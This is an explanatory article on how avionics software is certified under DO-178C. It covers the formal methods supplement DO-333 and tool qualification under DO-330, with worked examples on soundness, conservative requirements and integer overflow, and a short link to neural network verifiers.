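# Soundness and tool qualification for formal methods in certified avionics, and what they imply for neural network verifiers

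## How airborne software is approved and what counts as certification credit

Airborne software is the code that runs on an aircraft's computers, such as those that control the flight surfaces, engines and autopilot. Before a new type of aircraft can carry passengers, an aviation authority must approve its design, including the software. Most of the evidence that airborne software works comes from extensive testing and from people reviewing documents and code. Formal methods provide evidence through mathematical reasoning that covers every case a program can encounter, rather than only the cases tested.

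Since 2011, civil aviation has had written rules for using formal methods in place of some reviews and tests. The rules require the method of analysis to be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property is false. The program that carries out the analysis must also be shown to be trustworthy, through a process called tool qualification. Both requirements are part of a larger scheme for approving software.

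### The documents and their legal standing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The company that asks for approval is called the applicant. The aircraft must meet airworthiness requirements set by regulation, and applicants usually meet them for software by following DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote DO-178C together and issued it in December 2011. EUROCAE's edition has the same content and is numbered ED-12C.

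The DO-178 series goes back to 1982. *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), describes revision B, from 1992, as a complete rewrite. The committee that produced revision C had instructions to stay compatible with B where it could, so it changed the core document fairly little and put most of the new material, including the guidance on formal methods, into companion volumes.

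The FAA recognises DO-178C and its companions through an advisory circular, AC 20-115D, so they are not law. The circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), calls them an acceptable means of compliance "but not the only means". It is not mandatory, but an applicant who chooses this route has to follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) closely matches the FAA circular, after what Aviation Today (2017) described as two years of work with the FAA and industry. EASA requires any alternative to give an equivalent level of software safety, and must approve it for the particular product.

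So the scheme is formally voluntary but almost universally followed. Pothon and Ochem (2025) call DO-178C the primary document by which authorities approve commercial airborne systems. Their guide, *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software*, comes from a company that sells verification tools, and Pothon co-chaired the group that handled tool qualification for DO-178C.

### Software levels and the chain from requirements to code

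The amount of evidence an applicant must provide depends on how serious a failure could be. A safety assessment of the whole system, done outside DO-178C, assigns each piece of software one of five levels. The descriptions below follow *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a talk by an avionics researcher at Rockwell Collins.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | What that means on board |
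|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Deaths of everyone on board |
| B | Hazardous or severe | Serious injuries |
| C | Major | A significant reduction in safety margins |
| D | Minor | Annoyance to the crew |
| E | None | No effect on safety |

The evidence follows a chain of documents. For a stall warning, the system requirement might be that the crew get a warning before the wing stalls. The software team uses it to write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, such as raise the warning when the angle of attack passes a threshold that depends on the flap setting. The team then develops the software architecture and the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to work from. The low-level requirements might define one function, with its inputs and the exact condition under which it returns "warn". The programmer writes source code from them,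 and a compiler turns it into executable object code, the program loaded into the aircraft's computer.

At each link the applicant must meet objectives. Some apply to a document on its own. Low-level requirements, for instance, must be accurate, consistent and verifiable. Others apply to its relation to the document above it, so low-level requirements must also comply with the high-level requirements and trace back to them. Engineers mostly meet the objectives for requirements, design and source code by review and analysis, and those for executable object code by running tests. Further objectives cover whether all this checking was enough. To meet them, engineers show that every requirement has test cases and that the tests have exercised the structure of the code.

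Cofer counts 71 objectives for Level A. Lower levels have fewer, and Level E has none. For Level D, Holloway and Graydon reduce the core of the case to the claims that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements and that the executable object code satisfies the high-level requirements. Level C adds low-level requirements to the argument.

An objective states a result and leaves the method open. DO-178C describes activities for reaching each result, but an applicant can use different ones if the authority agrees, so a proof can take the place of a test. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in the document and found that the activities played almost no part in it.

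Their reconstruction also showed that, for many objectives, neither DO-178C nor its supporting volume explains why meeting a given group of them is enough to establish the larger claim. An applicant who wants to swap one kind of evidence for another therefore can't always look up what the original evidence was for.

Meeting every objective shows that the software does what its requirements state and nothing else, but not that the requirements were right. DO-178C relies on the separate system safety process to establish that, and a mathematical proof against the same requirements also depends on that process. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, an account of industrial experience at Airbus and Dassault-Aviation, Moy and Ledinot (2013) report no deaths from faulty implementation of software requirements since revision B came out in 1992. This impressive record leaves out accidents in which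 the software correctly implemented a bad requirement. They also report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development activities.

### Certification credit, and why a tool is not certified

Certification credit is an authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence satisfies a required objective. Applicants negotiate credit with the authority for specific objectives, not for using formal methods in general. For example, the authority might accept a particular analysis as sufficient to show that a component's low-level requirements comply with its high-level requirements on a particular aircraft.

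Applicants start negotiating with the certification authority early, through a document called the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. Those who use a supplement must state in the plan which objectives, from which documents, apply to which software components, and how their planned activities will satisfy them all. Cofer's sketch of what an applicant then tells the authority gives a fair idea of the culture. The applicant first explains which tool the team used for which objectives and why the team thinks the tool is acceptable, then why 1,000 tests are sufficient, and finally, "almost incidentally", reports the test results.

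Certification is legal recognition that a product, here an aircraft or a piece of its equipment, complies with the requirements. Qualification applies to the software tools that engineers use on the ground. A tool must be qualified when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output by other means. Qualification is meant to ensure that the tool provides at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

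A compiler shows how the rule works. A compiler error could put a fault directly into the aircraft, but Moy and Ledinot note that companies rarely qualify compilers because doing so takes a lot of effort. Companies instead check the compiler's output, mainly by testing the executable object code. But when developers skip tests because a tool has reported that a property holds, no later test may catch the tool's mistake.

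Pothon and Ochem also stress that a tool is qualified only for a specific project and a specific credit. A vendor can sell a "qualifiable" tool with most of the paperwork prepared, but a second project has to assess it again. Success on one project makes success on the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Where DO-333 and DO-330 fit

The committee produced seven documents. Besides DO-178C itself, they include DO-278A, its counterpart for ground-based systems such as air traffic management, and DO-248C, a volume of questions, answers and discussion papers. Three supplements adapt the core guidance to particular techniques: DO-331 for model-based development, DO-332 for object-oriented programming and DO-333 for formal methods. DO-330 covers tool qualification. It has its own complete set of objectives, and people outside aviation can use it too.

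A supplement adds to or modifies the objectives of DO-178C and cannot stand alone. DO-333, the formal methods supplement, applies once the applicant plans to use formal analysis as verification evidence, according to *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a 2010 account by committee members Brown, Delseny and colleagues. An applicant can write requirements in a mathematical notation without using DO-333.

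Before DO-333, Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs under DO-178B, but it had to present this as an alternative method of compliance and work out its acceptance with the authorities. According to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA project report, applicants can now obtain credit for formal methods without having to justify them as an alternative. They still have to show that the particular method is sound and address tool qualification under DO-330, which has five levels of rigour.

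### Three kinds of formal analysis

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. A model is formal if its syntax and semantics have exact mathematical definitions, so every expression in it has one meaning. Source code can itself be a formal model if the language is precise enough. Formal analysis is reasoning that accounts for every possible case in such a model. Brown and colleagues justify it by pointing out that a finite set of tests cannot in general verify a requirement that contains "always" or "never".

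DO-333 sorts formal analyses into three categories. One of these, deductive methods, builds a mathematical proof, usually with a theorem-proving program. Airbus uses a deductive method it calls unit proof. An engineer writes the low-level requirements for a C function as preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which the outputs must then satisfy. The tool then tries to prove that the code meets the postconditions whenever the preconditions hold. For a function that limits rudder commands, the precondition might be that the airspeed reading lies within the sensor's range, and the postcondition that the command never exceeds the limit for that airspeed.

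Model checking explores all possible behaviours of a model and looks for one that breaks the property. Cofer's example is the mode logic of a flight guidance system, which decides, for instance, whether the aircraft holds a heading or follows an approach path. The requirements include that exactly one mode is active and that vertical approach mode implies lateral approach mode. Each button press or captured signal can move the system to a new state, and there are soon too many combinations for a person to review. If the model checker finds a sequence of events that leaves two modes active, it returns that sequence as a counterexample, which an engineer can replay.

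The third category, abstract interpretation, replaces exact values with an overestimate of the values each variable could take. For example, the analyser follows the whole range of possible sensor readings through the program and works out a range for every later variable. If the overestimate includes no division by zero, the real program cannot divide by zero. Astrée, which finds run-time errors such as numeric overflows and out-of-bounds array accesses, works this way. Its designers tailored it to a restricted class of software because general-purpose tools of this kind tend to raise too many false alarms.

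Theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation suit different jobs, and one project can use them all. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied all three to the same dual-channel flight guidance system to illustrate the evidence each could supply. They didn't intend the work as a complete certification effort.

### Sound, complete and unknown

An analyser takes a program and a property and answers "proved", "false" (with a counterexample) or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it answers "proved", and complete if it answers "proved" whenever the property holds. An analyser can meet one condition without the other. For example, one that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, and one that always answers "proved" is complete but worse than useless, because it gives that answer even when the property is false.

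A small example shows how a sound analyser can be incomplete. A program reads a value *a* between 0 and 100, stores a copy of it as *b*, computes *d* = *a* − *b*, and then divides by *d* + 1. Since *d* is always 0, the divisor is always 1 and the division is safe. An analyser that tracks only ranges records that *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 100, but not that they are equal. It therefore computes that *d* lies between −100 and 100, and the divisor between −99 and 101. That range includes zero, so the analyser can't prove the division safe and reports "unknown", which is a false alarm for the engineer.

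An analyser might test a program only on the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and report "proved" if nothing goes wrong. If the program divides by *a* − 0.5, every test passes and the analyser reports "proved", but a reading of 0.5 crashes the program. The analyser is therefore unsound, even if its results for many other programs are correct.

Some incompleteness is unavoidable, because computability theory implies that no analyser can be sound, complete and certain to finish for every program and every property of interest. Tools reach practical limits sooner, as when a model checker gives no verdict because the model is too large for it.

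For certification, a false "proved" is much worse than an "unknown". After an "unknown", the engineer knows that the question is open and can refine the analysis or go back to testing and review. A false "proved" can lead the engineer to skip the test that would have found the fault. DO-333 therefore requires soundness but not completeness. The organisers' summary in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* (2015) warns that a method can be sound on one type of problem and unsound on another.

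### The same question for neural networks

A neural network verifier is a tool that tries to prove that a network's outputs meet a condition for every input in a given set. For a network that advises pilots on avoiding other aircraft, the condition might be that it never advises "no action needed" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead, for any distances, angles and speeds within stated ranges. The set contains far more inputs than anyone could test. Like an avionics analyser, the verifier returns "proved", "false" or "unknown", and a developer would want to use a "proved" result to justify doing less of some other work. DO-333 and DO-330 set out what an applicant must show before an authority accepts such a justification for conventional software, so they are a natural standard for judging a verifier's "proved" result.

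## Choosing which verification objectives formal analysis will satisfy

Before picking a tool, an applicant has to decide which objectives formal analysis will satisfy and which the team will keep meeting through review and testing. This choice largely determines how much extra work DO-333 requires. A team that proves properties of its source code can use the proofs in place of some code review and keep its unit tests unchanged. If it also wants to drop the unit tests, it must show that the properties still hold after compilation and replace the coverage measurements that normally show whether testing was thorough enough.

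DO-333 sets out its objectives in tables that mirror those of DO-178C. Five of the tables cover verification:

| DO-333 table | What the applicant verifies | What formal analysis can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| FM.A-3 | High-level requirements | Compliance with system requirements, accuracy, consistency |
| FM.A-4 | Low-level requirements and architecture | Compliance with high-level requirements, accuracy, consistency, partitioning integrity |
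| FM.A-5 | Source code | Compliance with low-level requirements and architecture, absence of run-time errors |
| FM.A-6 | Executable object code | Compliance with both levels of requirements, and robustness |
| FM.A-7 | The verification work itself | Coverage, property preservation, suitability of the formal method |

Partitioning integrity means that components sharing a computer can't interfere with one another. Robustness means that the software still behaves acceptably when its inputs are abnormal.

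### Requirements, design and source code

DO-178C already lets engineers verify requirements, design and source code by analysis, and Brown and colleagues treat formal analysis as one kind of such analysis. The existing objectives therefore do not change, and DO-333 only adds conditions on the formal method.

The main objective at each of these levels is compliance with the level above. If the team has written both levels formally, analysis can show that the lower satisfies the upper. For the stall warning, it would show that the condition in the low-level requirement produces a warning at every flap setting and angle of attack where the high-level requirement calls for one. Analysis can also support traceability in the opposite direction by showing that each low-level requirement is needed to satisfy some high-level requirement.

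Consistency means that requirements don't conflict. If one requirement calls for a warning at every angle above 14 degrees and another forbids it below 15 degrees, no program can satisfy both at 14.5 degrees. A tool can find this conflict before anyone writes code. The team has to resolve it before any further analysis, because a prover can derive any conclusion from contradictory requirements.

Formal notation also helps with accuracy because each statement has only one meaning. Formal analysis can check properties of an algorithm, such as whether a filter's output stays within its stated bounds, and can detect conflicts between a requirement and a formal description of the target computer.

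Formal analysis can't show that a derived requirement ought to exist. Developers add such requirements during design, without a direct source in the level above. They might decide, for example, that the software should ignore an angle-of-attack reading that jumps too far between two samples. A proof can establish that the code ignores such readings, but not that ignoring them is justified or that the limit on the jump is sensible. Brown and colleagues leave those questions to review.

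Someone must also check the translation from ordinary language into formal notation. DO-333 calls for a conservative representation, meaning that whatever is true of the formal version is also true of the original. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, gives the example of a power supply with three inputs, *x*, *y* and *z*. Input *x* turns the power on and *z* turns it off. An engineer simplifies the model by leaving out *y*, which can also turn the power on. The model then falsely implies that after *z* the power stays off until the next *x*. A conservative model would allow for the power coming back on before the next *x*, so it would prove less about the system, but nothing false. Joyce, a member of the subgroup that wrote the supplement, worried that nobody had settled how an applicant should demonstrate that a model is conservative when the original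 is informal text.

### A small proof and the credit it supports

An appendix to DO-333 works through a unit proof for a function that checks whether every location in a zone of flash memory holds the hexadecimal value FF. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* repeats the example in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language with its own proof tool.

The formal low-level requirement is that the function returns "OK" if every location holds 255, and "not OK" with a failure code otherwise. The engineer helps the prover by adding loop invariants, which are statements that hold on every pass through the loop. The main invariant is that all the locations examined so far hold the expected value. The tool uses these invariants to prove that the function meets its requirement whatever the memory contains, and that it never reads outside the zone. The zone has 1,024 locations of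 32 bits each, which allows far too many combinations to test.

AdaCore lists this work as contributing to objectives in four tables:

- In FM.A-4, the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and conform to standards.
- In FM.A-5, the source code complies with them.
- In FM.A-6, the executable object code complies with them and is robust.
- In FM.A-7, the team has achieved coverage and property preservation.

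Some of these objectives need further verification work, and functional tests of the whole system remain compulsory.

The example also shows why a person needs to review the translation. FF, or 255, is the largest value one byte can hold, but each location in AdaCore's version is a four-byte word, and the contract compares the whole word with 255. If the requirement was for every byte to be FF, a correctly initialised word would hold 4,294,967,295, and the proved function would report a failure. The proof is correct under either reading, and only someone who knows the purpose of the check can tell which reading is right.

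### Why executable object code is harder

Tests run the compiled program, so they can expose compiler errors as well as programming errors. A proof about source code does not directly verify the compiled program. Brown and colleagues describe executable object code as the biggest challenge in writing the guidance, because DO-178B provided only for testing as a way to meet the object code objectives. They conclude that formal analysis can replace some tests, but that testing will always be mandatory and will be the primary means of verifying object code.

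A few properties are easier to analyse in the compiled program than in the source. Two examples are worst-case execution time, the longest any run of a piece of code can take, and maximum stack usage, the most memory that nested function calls can occupy at once. Both depend on the instructions the compiler chose, so analysis tools work on the binary. A stack analyser can add up the memory needed along each possible chain of calls and report the largest total. Brown and colleagues say that formal methods can replace tests for these properties. According to Moy and Ledinot, Airbus uses such tools but doesn't regard them as an alternative to testing.

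Most requirements concern what the software computes, and Moy and Ledinot consider formal verification of these feasible only on source code. An applicant who verifies source code this way must also meet the property preservation objective, FM9 in table FM.A-7. Suppose a team proves that a function never lets a rudder command exceed its limit, but a faulty compiler optimisation then removes the limit check. The proof still holds for the source code, but it doesn't cover the program running on the aircraft.

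AdaCore calls property preservation "an open topic" and describes two approaches. One is to study how the compiler translates each kind of source construct. At Level A, DO-178C already requires the team to verify object code that it can't trace to source code. Moy and Ledinot suggest making the tracing easier by banning awkward language features and choosing compiler options that preserve the program's control flow. AdaCore points out that property preservation also requires the team to consider object code that it *can* trace, which may still be a wrong translation of the source.

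The other approach relies on SPARK contracts being executable. The team compiles the program with the contracts switched on as run-time checks, then runs its integration tests. If the compiler has mistranslated a function, its result should break the contract. *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) adds a second run with the checks switched off, as they are in the program that flies. The team compares the outputs of the two runs to confirm that compiling the contracts hasn't altered the rest of the code.

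Moy expects these runs to reveal a compiler error "with very high probability", and sees no reasonable way to show that a compiler preserves meaning in all possible cases. The evidence for the object code is therefore weaker than the source code proof, which covers every input, because integration tests check only the inputs they use. Unit tests also cover only some inputs, but they target each function's own limits, which integration tests may never reach. However, the approach adds little work, since the team has to run integration tests anyway.

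Moy wrote that AdaCore had discussed its process with the FAA and EASA, but that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333. At that date, the process was a vendor's proposal that the regulators had received favourably, and there was no record of them granting credit for it.

Proving properties of the object code itself would avoid the problem, but the analysis would have to give each machine instruction the same meaning as the processor does. *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* (O'Halloran and Tudor, 2017) describes a proof of concept built on a formal model of the ARM 7 instruction set and developed with a simple decision-making program written in C. The work targeted unmanned systems, for which the amount of testing seemed untenable.

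### What replaces structural coverage

When a team relies on tests, DO-178C requires it to measure structural coverage, which records the parts of the code that the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. If some code is unexercised, a test or requirement is missing, or the code is dead or deactivated. Dead code is there by mistake and can never run. Deactivated code, such as an option for another aircraft model, is there on purpose but isn't meant to run in this configuration.

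A proof doesn't execute anything, so this measurement has no meaning for it. DO-333 instead gives four objectives (FM5 to FM8 in table FM.A-7) that together serve the same purposes.

Complete coverage of each requirement takes little extra work, because a proof applies to every case that its assumptions allow. But the team must verify each assumption. The rudder-limit proof, for example, assumes an airspeed reading within the sensor's range. A broken sensor might send a reading outside that range, so the team must show that other code catches such readings first. In SPARK, the assumptions typically include the behaviour of code written in other languages and assertions that the tool couldn't prove automatically. Tests or reviews can support these assumptions.

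The team must also show that the set of requirements is complete, meaning that it specifies an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. Moy and Ledinot describe a check in which a tool confirms that the cases in a contract cover all inputs without overlapping, and a simple text search confirms that each case mentions each output. A person then reviews the result.

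AdaCore's own examples show how easily a contract can omit intended behavior. One procedure replaces every occurrence of *X* in an array with *Y*, but its contract requires only that each element that used to be *X* is now *Y*. A procedure that overwrote the entire array with *Y* would also satisfy it. Similarly, when the flash memory function finds a fault, it fills in four further fields of a failure record. The formal contract doesn't mention those fields, so the proof would succeed whatever the function wrote there. The team would need to extend the contract, or cover the fields in the written requirement and check them another way.

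Brown and colleagues say that the team must go back to structural coverage if it can't demonstrate completeness. A successful demonstration can show that the requirements for a function cover all of that function's inputs, but Moy and Ledinot note that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement. For example, the requirements for every other function may be complete even if nobody specified a stall warning.

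The third objective is to detect unintended data flow. The team compares the inputs that each output depends on in the code with those that the design allows. If the stall warning depends on cabin temperature, for example, either the code is wrong or a requirement is missing. Tools can automate this comparison when the design states the permitted dependencies in a formal notation.

For dead and deactivated code, DO-333 calls for "review or analysis (other than formal)". Moy and Ledinot trace this to computability theory. No practical tool can find all unreachable code without raising so many false alarms that it becomes useless. A tool that overestimates what a program can do is safe for ruling out division by zero, but it may treat a dead line as reachable and wrongly report that the program contains no dead code. Such a tool is unsound for this question, so a person has to look for dead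 code. The other three objectives make that job smaller, because the proof has already covered the code that can run and only unreachable code is left to find.

Joyce was less confident about this part of the guidance in 2011. Formal methods were not commonly used to detect unintended functions, and he didn't see how the tools available then could do it practically. He warned that without a workable replacement for structural coverage, a team might have to do almost as much testing as it would without proofs.

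Joyce also reports the subgroup's conclusion that a team could practically establish coverage of a software component by proof or by testing, but not by combining them. Using some tests to show that a component's object code complies with its requirements would make conventional structural coverage necessary again for that component. AdaCore's "hybrid verification" fits this rule if the team proves some whole components and tests the others. AdaCore also argues that the runs with contracts switched on don't count as requirements-based testing, because they are meant to confirm the proof. An applicant would be wise to get the authority to agree to this in the plan before giving up the unit tests.

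### Objective FM-10

Tables FM.A-3, FM.A-4 and FM.A-5 each add objectives about the use of formal methods. FM.A-5, for example, requires the team to show that its formal analysis cases and procedures are correct and to explain any discrepancies in the results. Table FM.A-6, which covers executable object code, adds none, so a reader might conclude that an applicant who applies formal methods to object code doesn't have to justify the method at all.

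The Forum for Aeronautical Software is a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group whose papers are informational rather than official guidance. Its *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that table FM.A-6 states what the team must show about the object code, which is the same whether the evidence comes from tests or proofs. As in DO-178C, the objectives about the quality of that evidence are in the next table, FM.A-7. One of them, FM-10, requires the formal method to be correctly defined, justified and appropriate. According to the forum, FM-10 applies whenever a team uses formal methods to verify object code against high-level or low-level requirements.

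An applicant should cite the table along with the objective number, because the same number can refer to different objectives in different tables. In AdaCore's list, FM10 in table FM.A-5 concerns the correctness of analysis cases and procedures, while FM13 is the objective about justifying the method. Whatever its number, that objective covers the precision of the notation, the soundness of the method and the assumptions behind each analysis.

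### Allocating objectives on a flight guidance system

NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned the flight guidance case studies from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012, expecting applicants to need more guidance than DO-333 gave them. Cofer and Miller applied each of the three kinds of analysis to a different aspect of the system and concentrated on evidence for the verification objectives in Section 6 of DO-178C. Each technique could also apply to other documents and objectives.

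Model checking suits the mode logic. If the low-level requirements are written as a state machine, the team can check them against high-level requirements such as the one-active-mode rule. The compliance evidence for table FM.A-4 would be the model, the formal properties and a verdict on each property. A reviewer would still have to confirm that the properties match the written requirements.

Abstract interpretation suits the source code. A report that rules out every overflow and out-of-bounds access would support the accuracy and consistency objective in FM.A-5, if an engineer had resolved each alarm. The report wouldn't show that the code selects the right mode.

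Theorem proving can handle requirements that are too large for a model checker, such as a rule for how two channels agree on which one is in control, whatever the delay between them. The evidence is a proof that a machine can recheck. The team would have to justify its assumptions about the channels separately, for instance that a message always arrives within a certain time.

None of these three analyses covers the compiled program, so a team that relied on them would still have to test the executable object code against both levels of requirements and measure structural coverage in the usual way. It would also have to meet the planning, configuration management and quality assurance objectives, which fall outside Section 6.

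## Justifying that the analysis method is sound

Once a team has allocated objectives to formal analysis, it must justify each method it plans to use. Brown and colleagues list three conditions in their account of the draft supplement:

- Every notation in the analysis has precise, unambiguous, mathematically defined syntax and semantics.
- The applicant justifies the soundness of each analysis method.
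- The applicant describes and justifies every assumption behind each analysis, such as those about the target computer or the range of the data.

Without the first condition, the second has no clear meaning. Soundness is a relation between an analyser's result and what the program does, and a program in an ambiguous language may do more than one thing. C, for example, doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates the two sides of an addition. If each side calls a function that changes the same variable, the sum can depend on which order the compiler chooses. An analysis that considers only one order could prove a property that fails under the other. To avoid this, the team can ban such expressions, or the analysis can cover both orders.

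According to AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, a guide from the company that sells Astrée, the published rule also requires each method to be appropriate for its objective. So a general statement that a method is sound doesn't show that it suits a particular program. AbsInt also quotes the supplement's warning that formal methods give assurance only about the aspects the model formalises. For instance, a model of mode logic that leaves out timing can't support claims about how quickly a mode changes.

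### Requirements that are too weak

A sound method can still prove the wrong thing if the formal requirement is weaker than the written one. A review or analysis must therefore show that the formal requirement is a conservative representation of the written one.

A model of behaviour, such as Joyce's power supply, is conservative if it allows everything the real system can do. A formal requirement is conservative if it demands at least as much as the original. Suppose the written requirement is that the stall warning starts within half a second. A formal version with a limit of 0.3 seconds is conservative, because any program that meets it also meets the original. A version that only requires the warning to start eventually is not conservative, because a warning that came a minute late would satisfy it.

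Under the stricter version, the analysis will reject a program that takes 0.4 seconds, even though that program is acceptable. If the written requirement just says "promptly", nobody can show that a time limit is conservative until someone decides what "promptly" means.

Joyce points out that engineers often deliberately build non-conservative models because they are useful for finding problems. This is a reasonable way to look for errors, since an engineer can check each counterexample against the real system. But a property proved for such a model may not hold for the system, so the proof can't support certification credit.

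### From "may not be true" to "is not true"

In the 2010 draft, a sound method never asserts that a property is true "when it may not ...". AbsInt quotes the published supplement's version of this sentence, which ends "when it is not true".

The two rules differ for an analyser that runs a program on ten inputs and reports "proved" if nothing goes wrong. If the property happens to hold for every possible input, the report satisfies the published rule because the property is true, but it breaks the draft's rule because the ten tests could have passed even if the property were false.

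In practice the two wordings rule out the same methods, because the condition covers every program a method might analyse. The ten-test analyser will eventually report "proved" for a program that fails on an eleventh input. The published wording is easier to work with because it states a mathematical fact that someone can try to prove, whereas "may not be true" could depend on how much a person knows. Cofer was still using the older wording in 2015.

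### A worked example with 16-bit integers

A short calculation shows how soundness depends on assumptions. A program reads two sensor values, *a* and *b*, each a whole number from 0 to 20,000, and averages them:

*s* = *a* + *b*
*m* = *s* / 2

The team wants to prove that *m* is never negative. It uses interval analysis, the kind of abstract interpretation that tracks only ranges. The rule for addition is that if *a* lies between *a*₁ and *a*₂, and *b* lies between *b*₁ and *b*₂, then *a* + *b* lies between *a*₁ + *b*₁ and *a*₂ + *b*₂, which follows from adding the inequalities. Division by 2 has a similar rule. Each rule gives a range that contains every value the operation can produce, so the same is true of any sequence of operations. The analysis is therefore sound for simple programs of this kind, provided that integers are unbounded.

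The analysis finds that *s* lies between 0 and 40,000 and *m* between 0 and 20,000, so it reports "proved". This result is correct in a programming language with integers of unlimited size.

Now suppose the program stores *s* as a signed 16-bit integer, which holds values from −32,768 to 32,767, and that larger results wrap around to the negative end. If both readings are 20,000, the sum should be 40,000, but the computer stores 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536, so the average comes out as −12,768. The rules of the analysis haven't changed, but the method is now unsound because it doesn't account for overflow.

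One remedy is to include the wraparound in the analysis. The stored sum can then be anything from 0 to 32,767 or from −32,768 to −25,536. The smallest single interval containing both ranges is −32,768 to 32,767, so the analysis puts *m* between −16,384 and 16,383. The analysis is sound again, but it can only report "unknown".

Another remedy is to assume that neither reading exceeds 16,000. The sum is then at most 32,000, which fits in 16 bits, so the original rules describe the computer correctly.

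| Arithmetic in the analysis | Range of each reading | Computed range of *m* | Verdict | Sound for the 16-bit program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited integers | 0 to 20,000 | 0 to 20,000 | Proved | No |
| 16-bit with wraparound | 0 to 20,000 | −16,384 to 16,383 | Unknown | Yes |
| Unlimited integers | 0 to 16,000 | 0 to 16,000 | Proved | Yes, if the assumed range is right |

The last row only helps if the team can verify the assumption. The sensors can send values up to 20,000, so the assumption is false unless something else limits the readings. The team might add code that replaces any reading above 16,000 with 16,000, and prove that this code always runs first. The requirements would have to allow this limit. The team would also need evidence of partitioning integrity to show that no other component can overwrite the readings before the program adds them.

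The assumption must also give an exact limit on the readings. The program is still safe with two readings of 16,383, which add up to 32,766, but two readings of 16,384 add up to 32,768, which wraps around to −32,768. An assumption that readings stay "around 16,000" would therefore be too vague to rule out overflow.

Wraparound is also an assumption about the language and compiler. C leaves the result of signed integer overflow undefined, so a compiler may not wrap the value. An analysis of C code has to treat such an overflow as an error or rely on a documented guarantee from the compiler.

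### What happens after an "unknown"

The "unknown" in the table is a correct answer, but it earns no certification credit because it isn't evidence that the property holds. The team has to meet the objective another way or change something so that a proof succeeds.

DO-333 accepts incomplete methods because no automatic analyser can settle every case. A person can sometimes settle a case it leaves open. Cousot (2010), in a talk at Rockwell Collins, noted that deductive methods rely on such help, for instance to guide a theorem prover, and that this reliance makes them costly and error-prone.

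In the averaging example, the "unknown" comes from a real fault, the overflow, which an engineer would find by investigating. One fix is to store the sum in 32 bits. Another is to compute *a*/2 + *b*/2, which never exceeds 20,000 and so needs no assumption about lower readings. The second fix changes some results slightly, because each division discards a remainder. For readings of 3 and 5, the program would compute 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4, and the requirement would have to allow that error.

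An "unknown" can cause problems even when most of the proofs succeed. If an analyser proves 990 of 1,000 arithmetic operations free of overflow, the team can rely on those proofs, but it can't claim the source code is free of overflows until it deals with the other ten. The consequences can be greater for executable object code, because a team can't mix proofs and tests to establish a component's coverage. One unproved requirement could therefore leave the team with much of the work that the proofs were supposed to save.

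This creates an incentive to turn "unknown" into "proved" by adding an assumption. The 16,000 limit is such an assumption, and it is legitimate only if the team verifies it.

### How each kind of analysis can become unsound

NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned Kestrel Technology to study these problems, with Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies as subcontractors. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, the work ran from 2014 to 2016, and the FAA encouraged it because formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification. In *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, Bush, Oglesby and colleagues assessed the theoretical soundness issues that might affect qualification for three categories of tool. As a separate task, they simulated the qualification of two actual tool sets.

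It makes sense to consider soundness one category at a time, because different kinds of analysis go wrong in different places. In deductive verification, a program goes through several transformations before a prover sees it. Lourenço, Frade and Pinto model how such tools work and consider the soundness of four steps separately:

- adding annotations, such as loop invariants, to the program
- replacing each loop with code that doesn't repeat
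- rewriting the program so that it assigns each variable only once
- generating the logical formulas, called verification conditions, that the prover must prove

A mistake in any of these steps can result in a correct proof about a different program. For example, a sound treatment of loops checks that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it. If a method skipped the second check, an engineer could write a false invariant and use it to prove a false result.

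Deductive methods also depend on axioms, which are statements that the prover accepts without proof. Suppose an engineer adds the seemingly obvious axiom that the absolute value of a signed 16-bit integer is never negative. The axiom is false for −32,768 if the computer uses wraparound, because 32,768 doesn't fit in a signed 16-bit integer and the computer returns −32,768 instead. If the prover's input also includes a definition of how the computer calculates absolute values, the axiom contradicts that definition and the prover can prove anything. Joyce therefore lists the soundness of added axioms separately from that of the underlying logic, the software tools and the assumptions about the subject matter.

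Model checking can mislead if the model differs from the program, as Cousot warned, or if the search is limited. Lourenço and colleagues distinguish between tools that treat loops conservatively and tools that examine them only up to a bound. Suppose a loop processes up to 100 records and writes outside its memory on the eleventh. A tool that follows only ten passes will miss the error. Its result is sound for the first ten passes but not for the whole loop. A ten-pass check can support a claim about the whole loop only if the team also proves that the loop never runs more than ten times.

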